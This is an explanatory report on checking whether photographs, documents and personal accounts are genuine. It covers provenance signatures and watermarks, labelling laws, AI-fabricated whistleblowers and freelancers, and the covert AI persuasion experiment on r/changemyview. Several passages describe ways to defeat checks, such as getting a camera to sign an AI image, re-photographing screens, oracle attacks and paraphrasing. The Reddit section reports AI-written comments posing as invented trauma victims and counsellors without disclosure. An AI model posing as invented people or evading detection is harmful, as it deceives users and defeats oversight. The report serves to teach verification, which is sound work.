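A valid signature shows which device or program signed the file and that the protected data haven't changed since. It doesn't show that the scene was real or the caption true. C2PA's explainer (2025) notes that Content Credentials don't indicate whether provenance data are true. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer.

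A signature still helps against some common deceptions. If a reliable timestamp shows that the railing photograph existed in 2024, the photograph can't show a crash that happened last Tuesday, even if it is captioned that way. The signature also prevents someone from adding a second lorry and passing the edited photograph off as the phone's original file.

### How a false picture can pass the check

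Someone could generate a picture of a bent railing, display it on a good monitor and photograph the monitor with a phone that signs its pictures. The signature would be valid because the phone did take that photo at the recorded time and place. The specification lets devices attach a depth map, which might reveal a flat screen but wouldn't expose a scene staged with real objects.

An attacker can also get a device to sign a file it never captured. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a photographer made a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid long afterwards. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

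In the Nikon case, a forger faked Content Credentials by using a genuine camera's signing key, without breaking the cryptography. The claim in C2PA's FAQs that faking them would require breaking current cryptographic standards is therefore wrong in practice. Young and colleagues think a conventional offline camera can't support high-confidence results at all, and they recommend protecting the signing process inside secure hardware. Certificates can now record how secure the signing device is, so a careful checker should look at that security level as well as whether the signature is valid.

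Golaszewski and colleagues also found that:

- They could replace a timestamp without checking software noticing.
- They could change the location in a Google Pixel 10 Pro photograph, because the phone had left it out of the data that the hash protects.
- An image from an Arizona state pilot passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

The researchers advise against relying on Content Credentials yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems right if "relying" means accepting a picture because a tool validated its credential. A reporter can still use a credential as a lead, by asking for the original file and comparing its time and place with other records. Better software could fix most of these faults, but it can't stop people from photographing staged scenes. Version 2.3 includes some of the researchers' suggestions,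 but they say version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### Few viewers ever see a credential

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023. Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone and a Sony video camera also have them, and that the initiative, which promotes the standard, has more than 6,000 members. Membership is a poor measure of how many photographs people sign, and most people still use phones and apps that don't sign them.

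Many credentials also disappear before they reach the viewer. Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them. The AI Incident Database records a Washington Post test in which reporters posted a signed AI-generated video to eight platforms. None kept the credential or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any indication of where the video came from.

Platforms can read a file's credential during upload and show a label to viewers. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos in early 2026 on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of theirs, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. All except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025, when the five platforms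 together labelled 169 of 516 posts.

Part of the problem is that companies record the same fact in different places. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from a standards body for news media, reports that LinkedIn seemed to read C2PA data but ignore the older photo metadata that Meta used, while Instagram seemed to do the reverse. Pinterest read both, but couldn't interpret the version of C2PA data in Google's images.

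The journalist had no reason to remove the marks before posting, but people who want to deceive have one, so platforms probably label less of their material. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found a visible label on only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation it identified. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the platforms and posts differed. Neither measures how often platforms show that a genuine photograph came from a camera, which is what the neighbour needs them to show.

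### What it means to find a watermark

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata. When someone generates an image, a program adds a pattern of small changes that people can't easily see, and a matching detector later looks for that pattern. A watermark usually holds much less information than a manifest. It may identify the company whose tool made the image, or carry a reference number that lets a checker recover a lost manifest from a database.

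The most widely used system is Google's SynthID. In May 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reported Google's figure of more than 100 billion watermarked images and videos. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public detector that also covers output from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple due to follow.

Finding a watermark is strong evidence that AI made or altered a file, but finding none is weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose half of all AI-generated photographs come from tools that add a watermark, the mark survives in 80% of those, and a detector wrongly finds a mark in 1 of every 1,000 camera photographs. The detector then finds a mark in 40% of AI-generated photographs, compared with 0.1% of camera photographs.

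| | AI-generated | From a camera | Probability of AI, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds a mark | 40% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Detector finds nothing | 60% | 99.9% | 38% |

If liars avoid tools that add watermarks, so that only 5% of their images carry a detectable one, finding no watermark lowers the probability that an image is fabricated only from 50% to 49%. OpenAI's *Content provenance* likewise warns that a "not detected" result from its own detector can mean that the watermark has degraded, that the image came from an older model, or that another company's AI made it.

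Ordinary handling can also hide a watermark. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that SynthID's detector missed a Google AI image when it was photographed on a screen. It also cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Photographing a monitor with a camera that signs its files could therefore hide a watermark and give the picture a valid camera credential.

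A mark doesn't show that the event was invented, either. SynthID covers images altered with AI as well as those generated by it. If the neighbour uses an AI tool to remove a passer-by's face, her photograph may carry a watermark even though the railing is real. Someone who wanted to discredit her could make a trivial AI edit to her picture and point to the watermark. Young and colleagues call this kind of trick a reversal attack and suggest that checking tools should show where in the picture the edits are.

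Written accounts are harder to watermark. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat every text watermark and that detection gets worse on short passages. A patient's forum post is usually short, and anyone who wanted to hide AI's role in writing it could paraphrase it.

### Labelling law in the EU and California

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and an amending regulation gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026. The duty now covers both. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the European Commission has published guidelines and that there is a voluntary code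 of practice on marking.

California's AI Transparency Act was due to start on 1 January 2026, but legislators delayed it until 2 August. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that it covers publicly available services with more than a million monthly users. These services must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The rules don't cover text, so they don't require a service to mark a fake patient's complaint that it generates in writing.

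*California Assembly Bill 853* will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users include a hidden disclosure in what they capture. The camera and phone rule could help honest photographers most, but they would still have to choose to sign.

These laws should make marks more common in the output of large commercial services. They will probably have less effect on determined liars, who can run a downloaded model without its watermark. Free detectors may even help them. Young and colleagues warn of "oracle attacks", in which someone keeps editing an image and testing it until the detector no longer finds the mark. They recommend extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before companies open their detectors to the public.

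### The risk to the photographer

The details that make a photograph easier to check can also identify the person who took it. In the specification's example, the manifest includes the camera's details and location. Someone who photographs soldiers from a bedroom window may not want to publish either.

In Just Security, researchers working with the human rights group WITNESS support provenance tools but want them to preserve the privacy and anonymity of communities at risk. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that companies could ignore the standard's privacy guidance when they build products. It notes that, according to C2PA's own study of possible harms, the system could lead to loss of control over personal information and suppression of speech.

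C2PA responds that signing is optional, that people can remove some details later, and that the core specification doesn't attribute content to individuals or organisations. Separate extensions do that for people who want credit for their work. This protects names well, but a time and a place can be enough to identify someone. The specification also "strongly" encourages, but doesn't require, product makers to let creators control what a manifest includes. Optional signing protects people only if viewers don't hold a missing credential against them.

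Privacy features have also caused some of the security faults. The Pixel left the location unprotected so that users could remove it later, which let the researchers insert a false one. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest handling such removals with additional signatures instead, which would let users remove the location without leaving it open to forgery.

### Which personal records are hardest to fake?

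Most evidence for personal accounts is messages, letters and payments, which rarely carry Content Credentials. The *Just Security* researchers suggest that judges ask about the metadata of a video or photograph, how and where someone found the file, and who has handled it since. The same questions help rank other records by how easy they are to fake.

| Record | What it adds | What a liar could still do |
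|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Exact words and a date to check | Generate it, or rename a contact and stage the chat |
| Exported chat | The surrounding conversation, including replies and gaps | Edit the file, or have an LLM write the whole exchange |
| Copy extracted from the device | Account details, stored times and traces in other parts of the phone | Send the messages from a second phone |
| Record direct from a bank, carrier or hospital | A source the claimant doesn't control | Deceive or bribe someone inside, or have created a misleading record earlier |

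An exported chat mainly guards against selective quotation, since it should include any later message in which the doctor offered an examination. But many apps export chats as plain text, which anyone can edit in seconds. An export is therefore more useful than a screenshot for checking what an honest person may have left out, but it is only slightly better evidence that the person is honest.

A forensic examiner who copies the app's data from the phone makes forgery much harder, because a forger has to keep the stored times, account numbers, notifications and backups consistent. The examiner can also hash the copy to show that nobody changed it afterwards. The data won't show who was holding the other phone. But if the patient saved her sister's number under the doctor's name, the copy should reveal the number, and a reporter can call it.

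Suppose 40% of truthful patients and 4% of liars would hand over their phone. If the contents support the story, the likelihood ratio is 10, compared with 2 for the easily forged screenshot. Refusing has a ratio of about 0.6, so it should lower a 50% probability that a patient is truthful only to about 38%. Honest patients may refuse because their phones hold photographs, other people's messages and other things they prefer to keep private.

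An institution's record is usually stronger still, provided the institution supplies it directly. If the patient downloads a bank statement and forwards it, a reader has to consider whether she altered it. Institutional records also tend to cover less. A phone company can usually confirm that two numbers were connected for four minutes, but not what anyone said.

The record-holder may also have a stake in the dispute. A bank has little reason to lie about a taxi fare, but a clinic facing a complaint has some reason to leave an awkward remark out of its notes. The appointment log is more reliable than the doctor's summary, because software usually creates it before anyone complains. The patient's recording may be better evidence of what was said than anything the clinic holds.

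Signatures could be most useful on documents like these. C2PA says that PDF files have supported signatures with the same type of certificate since 2000. If a hospital signed its appointment letters, a patient could post one and readers could check that the hospital issued it and that she hadn't changed the date. A phone's signature shows only that the phone produced a file, but a hospital knows whether it made the appointment and would have to answer for a false letter.

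## How can a journalist check a source who offers a story and documents?

Most documents that reach a reporter aren't signed by an institution such as a hospital, and the sender is often a stranger who wants to stay anonymous. In January 2026, one such stranger fooled many people online and, for about a day, an experienced technology reporter.

### The delivery company whistleblower

On 2 January, a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession. The writer claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a large food delivery company, posting from a burner laptop at a public library. Pringle (2026), in *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim*, lists the main allegations. The company supposedly slowed ordinary orders by five to ten minutes so that "priority" orders would look faster. It also allegedly gave drivers a hidden "desperation score" and stopped showing better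 orders to those who accepted every badly paid one.

According to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026), the post got more than 87,000 upvotes and about 5,000 comments, as well as more than 36 million views on X. The post named no company, but executives at DoorDash and Uber publicly denied that it was about their companies. These denials were weak evidence, since a guilty company would probably have denied it too.

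Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how Casey Newton, the newsletter's founder, tried to verify the story. He contacted the poster, who replied on the messaging app Signal nine minutes later and asked to remain anonymous. Newton said he would do his best but needed to verify the poster's identity. The poster sent a picture of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name and photograph covered.

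The next morning the poster sent an 18-page report, dated October 2024 and marked "Confidential" on every page, which appeared to come from a research group at Uber. It was full of charts and formulas for the system behind the desperation score. Newton lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense, and at first he believed it. The report also supported every other allegation in the post, including some about regulators that had no obvious place in a paper on software. This close match should have counted against the report, because a real paper written more than a year before the Reddit post would be unlikely to match it point for point.

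The poster said other reporters had the report too, and asked when Newton would publish. Newton asked for current or former colleagues who could help him understand it, and the poster replied, "Not really." Newton then uploaded the badge image to Google's Gemini, which can check images for a SynthID watermark. Gemini's output indicated that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

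### Which checks carried weight?

Text detectors were little help. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* quotes tests that The Verge ran on the 586-word post. Copyleaks, GPTZero and Pangram classified it as probably AI-written, while ZeroGPT and QuillBot classified it as human-written. Among the chatbots, Gemini and Claude labelled it AI-written, and ChatGPT's answer was inconclusive. Even a unanimous result would have settled little because, as Slashdot's commenters pointed out, a real whistleblower might ask an AI to reword a post so that nobody at work recognised the style.

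The watermark was much stronger evidence, but a genuine employee might have used a Google AI tool to cover the name and photograph, which could also have left a watermark. Uber made that explanation much less likely when it confirmed that badges with the Uber Eats brand don't exist. Uber had an interest in the matter, but thousands of current and former employees know what its badges look like, so a lie would have been easy to expose.

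Newton also showed the report to a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who found several mistakes. The engineer explained that such companies describe their experiments in narrowly focused documents and don't write down sinister plans for exploiting workers and evading regulators. This check required someone who knew the industry and had no connection to the source, but no software.

### Why nobody would go to so much trouble

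The story was easy to believe because parts of it resembled things delivery companies had done. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) mentions pay structures that used customers' tips to subsidise drivers' base pay, and Uber once had a secret tool, Greyball, for avoiding regulators. Jones's *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (2026) reports that some news outlets gave the allegations credibility before other journalists exposed the evidence as fake.

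Pixel Envy's blog post *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* argues that the companies' bad reputation was a reason for *more* scepticism. This is only partly right, because a record of misconduct does make new misconduct more likely. But the record is public, so anyone inventing a whistleblower can build the story from it, and a story that matches old headlines is weak evidence that the source has inside knowledge.

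Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found the report highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to put together. When forgery took that much work, it was reasonable to assume that nobody would write 18 technical pages and fake a badge just to troll a reporter. By 2026, he notes, a machine could generate the report in minutes and the badge in seconds, so a hoaxer needed hardly any motive. Nobody has established the hoaxer's motive. Alex Schultz, a Hard Reset reporter whom Pixel Envy quotes, also exchanged messages with the poster and thinks the aim was to defame Uber Eats. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes the newsletter Indicator, assumed it was a prank.

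Newton never published the allegations as fact, and he thinks no good reporter would have done so based on one document from an unknown source. So the old rule about finding a second source still worked. But following it took up his time, and Mantzarlis warns that fabricators can now send reporters far more evidence that is good enough to need checking.

### The woman who invented a town

Newton was checking a source for a story he would write himself. An editor who buys a story from a freelancer has to rely on the freelancer to have checked the sources. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* that at least six publications ran articles by "Margaux Blanchard", beginning in April 2025.

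Jacob Furedi, who runs the magazine Dispatch, caught Blanchard by asking about a town in her pitch. She had proposed a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that had supposedly become a secretive training ground for death investigators, but he could find no such town. She replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and that she had learned of it partly through public records requests. Furedi asked to see the requests, and she ignored the question in her next email. He alerted the trade publication Press Gazette.

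Press Gazette then searched for the people in her published work. A Wired article about couples who married inside video games quoted "Jessica Hu", described as a Chicago officiant who had made a name for herself with online ceremonies. An SFGate article on Disneyland fans quoted "Kayla Reed", said to have more than 100,000 followers. Press Gazette found no sign of either, which was strong evidence that they were invented, because people whose work depends on publicity leave traces. An editor would learn very little from the same search for a teenager on a waiting list for mental health care, the subject of another Blanchard article.

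Tobitt reports in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* that Wired had already grown suspicious because Blanchard couldn't supply the details its payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. The request prompted an editor to look again, though it proved nothing, since many honest freelancers prefer PayPal. Two AI detectors rated the article as likely human-written, but Wired concluded that it was invented after examining its details more closely and corresponding further with the writer. Wired admitted that it had skipped the full fact-check and the senior editor's read that first-time contributors should generally get.

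Another editor exposed Blanchard by accident. While rejecting a vague pitch, the editor made up an example of the kind of person the article would need, and Blanchard wrote back promising to interview that person. An editor could set the same trap on purpose, but an honest writer might also go along with a mistaken suggestion out of politeness, so such a reply is a reason to ask more questions rather than proof of deception.

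Blanchard's published work also helped her get more published. One editor who rejected her early on had noticed that her writing samples were other people's academic papers with her name pasted over theirs. He said he might have fallen for the pitch if he had already seen her bylines in well-known publications. Six bylines looked like six newsrooms vouching for her, but if each newsroom relied on the earlier bylines, all six were little more evidence than one.

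### How many essays did Business Insider remove?

Different reports give different totals because they count different batches. Business Insider removed two first-person essays by Blanchard on 19 August 2025, one about working from home as a parent and one about having a first child at 45. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* found that Business Insider later deleted at least 34 more under 13 other bylines, bringing the total to at least 36. The Daily Beast lists 14 names for these 13 bylines, presumably because it counts "Nate Giovanni" and "Nathan Giovanni" as one author. It couldn't reach any of the supposed authors, so nobody knows whether Blanchard had anything to do with these essays.

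Personal essays are hard to check in the usual way, because they may not quote anyone an editor could call. The Daily Beast instead compared essays by the same author. "Tim Stevensen" mentioned two daughters and a son in one essay and "sons" in another four months later. The Daily Beast also used reverse image searches to find other copies of the essays' pictures online. Stevensen's family photograph showed a different man, who had published it in a British newspaper months earlier. A house that another author had supposedly bought near Houston in 2019 was a new building for sale in Dallas in 2025.

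An editor could have made both checks before publication. The image search is now less useful, because a newly generated family photograph has no earlier copy to find. Comparing the essays still works if the liar is careless. The Daily Beast's AI detector, however, didn't identify the essays as written word for word by AI, and a person may well have invented some of them without it.

Contacting a named author can also be inconclusive. One of the bylines matched the name of a real Nigerian-born writer. Talking Biz News quotes a Washington Post report in which he denied writing for any platform and said someone had recently compromised his email account. But the Post found that his account on X had shared one of the essays, in a post that disappeared after the newspaper contacted him. An emailed denial can't establish whether he wrote the essay or somebody else used his name and accounts.

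### Asking the people in the story

The freelancer "Victoria Goldiee" mostly attributed her quotations to real people, so an editor could check with them. In September 2025, The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, invited pitches on the privatisation of health care. Goldiee proposed a story about "membership medicine" and said she had already interviewed several people, including a well-known Toronto doctor, Danielle Martin. After the magazine decided to commission the story, its editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, checked with Martin, who had never heard of Goldiee.

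He then contacted people in Goldiee's published articles, mostly by email. A Pennsylvania professor quoted on climate memes said she hadn't spoken to any reporter about the research, and that her subject was communications, not psychology. Designers and architects quoted in a Dwell feature, or their representatives, said they hadn't talked to Goldiee. A Scottish law professor said the same about an article in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, but added that the quotation was "the sort of thing I might say".

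The Scottish journal's editor said the quotations in the articles raised no red flags because they were what he would have expected those people to say. But an LLM can produce a plausible quotation for anyone whose views are online, so sounding like the speaker is not good evidence that a quotation is real. An editor can email the speaker to check whether the conversation took place.

This check has limits. One expert in the Dwell feature didn't remember speaking to Goldiee and found no message from her, but couldn't be sure. Scotland's justice secretary didn't answer, which doesn't amount to a denial. An actor's publicist confirmed that Goldiee had interviewed him for Vogue Philippines, so at least some of her record was true. Her Guardian essay about discovering underground music in England quoted nobody, which made it hard to check. The Guardian took it down pending a review.

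Hune-Brown finally spoke to her by phone. When he asked where in Toronto she lived, she named a major street. She said her missing Canadian articles were mostly in print, and that her personal assistant had interviewed Martin. She answered quickly, and each answer was possible on its own. When he told her that the Scottish professor denied speaking to her, she hung up. His questions worked because he had already researched what several of the answers should be.

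### When the publisher invents the writer

Fact-checkers can't protect readers if their own employer invents people. In September 2026, the news site Futurism published *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), an investigation into Brown Brothers Media. The company bought established websites and filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by Futurism's count. It claimed 50 million page views a month in 2025. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* reports that the company used more than 50 author personas, many with fabricated credentials.

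*A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Space Daily, a site more than thirty years old, presented "Dr. Katherine Chen" as a former engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and "Dr. James Whitfield" as a researcher at the European Space Agency. The agency told Futurism that it had no record of ever employing Whitfield. NASA declined to comment, and its website didn't mention Chen, which is weaker evidence because most engineers never appear on their employer's website. The company behind Space Daily then conceded that before May 2026 its sites had used bylines that "did not identify real people", and that some of the credentials were false.

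Readers could have found warning signs without calling anyone. A.V. Club's *Read This* notes that the fake authors' lives contained impossible continuity errors. The volume was suspicious too. Brown Brothers Media's *Our Publications* lists 13 publications and "25+" editors and writers. Even 3,000 articles a month would mean 120 for each of 25 people. But few readers count articles, and Space Daily's long history made its authors look trustworthy. Publicity had more effect than any private enquiry. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, within two weeks of the investigation.

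Asking an employer doesn't always give such a clear result. *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* (Rijo, 2026) describes writers whose work appeared in Forbes, Entrepreneur and CIO. Two agencies named as employers denied employing them, but the cases remain unresolved. "Cannot verify" is the right wording because a real person may write under a pen name or exaggerate a job.

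| Case | What failed | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery whistleblower | Text detectors, and trust in a long technical report | The watermark, a former engineer's opinion, Uber's answer about its badges |
| Margaux Blanchard | Earlier bylines, two text detectors | Searching for the town and the people, asking for records |
| Other Business Insider essays | Editing without checking the author's identity, a text detector | Comparing essays, reverse image searches |
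| Victoria Goldiee | Earlier bylines, quotations that sounded right | Emailing the people quoted, then a phone call |
| Brown Brothers Media | The reputation of the websites it bought | Asking the employer named in a biography |

### A working procedure

Suppose the patient from the forum offers a reporter her complaint, the screenshot of her doctor's message and a friend's phone number. The reporter could proceed as follows:

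1. Establish who she is through a channel she didn't supply. Anyone can create a LinkedIn profile, and a phone number she provides could belong to an accomplice. The reporter could look up her workplace's number, ask for her by name without mentioning the clinic, and then arrange to meet her.
2. Get records from whoever holds them. With her written consent, the clinic can send its appointment log straight to the reporter. If she doesn't want the clinic to know about the story, she can log in to its patient website on the reporter's laptop, after the reporter has typed in the address. One genuine record doesn't vouch for the others. Newton recalls that the emails leaked from Emmanuel Macron's campaign in 2017 included both real and forged ones.
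3. Ask unexpected questions, live, that somebody else can also answer. The reporter might ask which entrance she used or whether the doctor was running late. Honest people forget such things, so a confident answer that turns out to be wrong is more telling than "I don't remember".
4. Contact the people she names. The reporter should look for the friend's number independently and ask what the patient told her that evening before repeating any of the story. The doctor should get a chance to answer the specific allegation.
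5. Publish what the reporter did and didn't confirm. The article might state that the clinic's log shows a four-minute appointment without an examination, that a friend heard about it the same evening, and that nobody else was present when the doctor spoke.

The same openness matters when a story turns out to be false. Business Insider replaced the deleted essays with a note that they "didn't meet Business Insider's standards", which could also describe minor errors. The Scottish journal's editor told readers that the quotations were probably fabricated. Only a notice that specific warns other editors who come across the same byline.

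No newsroom can fully check every tip it gets. Suppose it receives 200 tips, of which 10 are true, and a full check takes eight hours. Checking them all would take 1,600 hours. A 20-minute first check that stops 80% of false tips and 10% of true ones would leave 38 false and 9 true tips, and the total time for both rounds would fall to about 440 hours. The newsroom would still lose one true story in ten, so the first check should be one that honest people rarely fail, such as confirming that the town the source names exists.

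Editors can also spot-check freelancers with little trouble for honest writers. If a writer has invented 8 of the 10 people in an article, an editor who tries to contact two at random has a 98% chance of picking at least one invented person. If only two are invented, the chance is 38%, so the check is better at catching writers who invent most of their sources than those who invent a few. Newcomers may fare worse without such checks. After weeks of investigating Goldiee, Hune-Brown returned to his remaining pitches, suspected that some were from promising young writers, and couldn't bear to look for them.

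### Sources who cannot give their names

The whistleblower vanished when Newton asked for a name, but a genuine Uber engineer might have done the same. Suppose half of genuine whistleblowers and 90% of hoaxers refuse to identify themselves. A refusal then lowers a 50% probability that the source is genuine only to 36%. If the newsroom offers sources a safer way to identify themselves, and only 15% of genuine ones still refuse while hoaxers refuse as often as before, a refusal lowers the probability to 14%. Better protection therefore loses fewer honest sources and makes a refusal stronger evidence of a hoax.

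One safer way is for a single editor to meet the source, look at an identity card and a recent payslip, and keep no copies. The editor then tells colleagues only that the source works where they claim to. The editor is vouching for the source as the union official did for the cleaner, but with the newsroom's reputation at stake instead of the union's. The editor and the source should agree beforehand what the newsroom will do if a court demands the name, and whether the promise of confidentiality still holds if the source has deliberately lied.

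Some checks that suit the patient would endanger an employee. A call to the company's switchboard or an email from a work account, which the employer can usually read, may start a search for the leaker. A reporter can ask former employees what the badges look like without revealing that anyone has sent one. When seeking the company's response, the reporter can describe a document's contents instead of forwarding it, because small differences between copies may show whose copy leaked.

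Reporters should also think before uploading a confidential file to a detector or chatbot, since that gives another company a copy. Newton did no harm by showing Gemini a badge, because the badge was fake. If it had been a real Google badge, uploading it to Google's chatbot could have exposed the source.

Confirming that someone works for a company doesn't confirm what they say about it. An employee with a grudge can fabricate an 18-page report as easily as a stranger can, and can make it more convincing with inside details, such as what the badges look like. The reporter still needs a second person, or a record that didn't come from the source, to support the allegation, and should tell readers if only the source's job has been confirmed.

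## What can platforms do about invented personal accounts?

A reporter can spend days on one source, but moderators of a large forum deal with thousands of strangers and can seldom question any of them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested how persuasive invented people could be on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers replied with AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary members, and didn't tell the forum or Reddit until they had finished.

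AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the post in which the moderators told the forum about the experiment. The invented people included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used an LLM to classify 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. The LLM classified 43% as claiming an identity and 65% as appealing to personal experience. The identities include nationalities and professions, so the share with invented trauma must be smaller than 43%.

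### The design and the result

For each post, LLMs drafted 16 replies, another LLM picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment. The researchers randomly assigned posts to three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received an LLM's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The third version used an LLM that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

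The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, more than the released archive holds. The researchers' unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers 1,061 posts, of which they analysed 478 after discarding those that had since disappeared. The personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the third version 9%. Human comments that replied directly to a post, the comparison group, earned deltas 2.7% of the time.

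The discarded posts can't explain a gap that large. If the three versions had equal shares of the 478 posts, they earned about 70 deltas. Even if none of the 583 discarded posts had earned a delta, the rate would be 6.6%, more than double the human rate. But the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI replies, and the human average includes many hasty one-sentence replies. The AI also skipped posts that needed recent knowledge. A delta records what someone was willing to concede in a thread, and that concession may not last.

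The experiment can't show that the invented identities were what persuaded people, because no version used the same arguments without them. It also doesn't show that personalising helped, since 18% and 17% are well within each other's margins of error.

According to the draft, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence that the disguise worked than it sounds, because users may have thought the forum's Rule 3 forbade them from saying so. The moderators had to clarify that the rule didn't forbid discussing fake accounts under their announcement. By then, Reddit itself had removed 21 of the 34 accounts for breaking its terms of service, leaving 13 active.

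### The complaint and the responses

The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university. They asked it to oppose publication, apologise publicly, review its approval of the study, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the ethics commission again. The commission replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator, but that the risks were minimal and didn't justify suppressing the findings.

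Reddit took a harder line and banned the remaining accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, calling the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that its ethics committee had advised them beforehand to follow the platform's rules but could not require it. It also told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left before the study began. The researchers apologised and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, promised to stop using the data.

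In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members will still trust that they aren't talking to bots. The ethics commission told the moderators that the researchers believed the bot "did little harm". That view overlooks the loss of trust, which mainly harms real survivors who post there afterwards.

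### How much personal writing comes from AI?

Nobody has counted invented personal accounts. Researchers have instead estimated how much AI writing appears on sites where people go to read about each other's experiences, and their methods give quite different figures.

La Cava and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024. They included only comments of at least 250 tokens (roughly 190 words) and counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 99%. The highest share in any month was 8.5%, on r/teenagers in February 2023, while r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth had very little. These rules exclude short comments and miss much AI text. They may also have let through some false positives, since r/teenagers scored high throughout a period that began eleven months before ChatGPT came out.

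In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) averaged an AI detector's scores for each forum instead of labelling individual posts. They compared how the averages changed between 2021–22 and 2024–25 in advice forums and in hobby forums. If the detector always scores certain writers too high, it does so in both periods, so the error cancels out. To convert scores into shares of AI posts, they had LLMs write posts to match real titles. Posts by GPT-4o scored 2.48 points above human ones, so a relative rise of 0.053 points implies a relative increase of about 2.1 percentage points in the share of AI posts.

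Across four LLMs, the estimate was 2 to 3 percentage points more for advice forums and 3 to 5 points more for support forums such as r/GriefSupport, though comments in support forums rose by only about 1 point. These figures are relative to hobby forums, which may contain AI posts too. They probably also understate light editing, because an LLM wrote the test posts in full. They therefore don't contradict the r/ADHD study, in which a different detector flagged 21 of 100 posts from 2025.

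The simplest estimate for reviews comes from Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* covers nearly 30,000 reviews of best-selling products, according to Retail TouchPoints. The 3% is the share of reviews written by AI, which may include reviews from customers who bought the product and asked ChatGPT to describe it.

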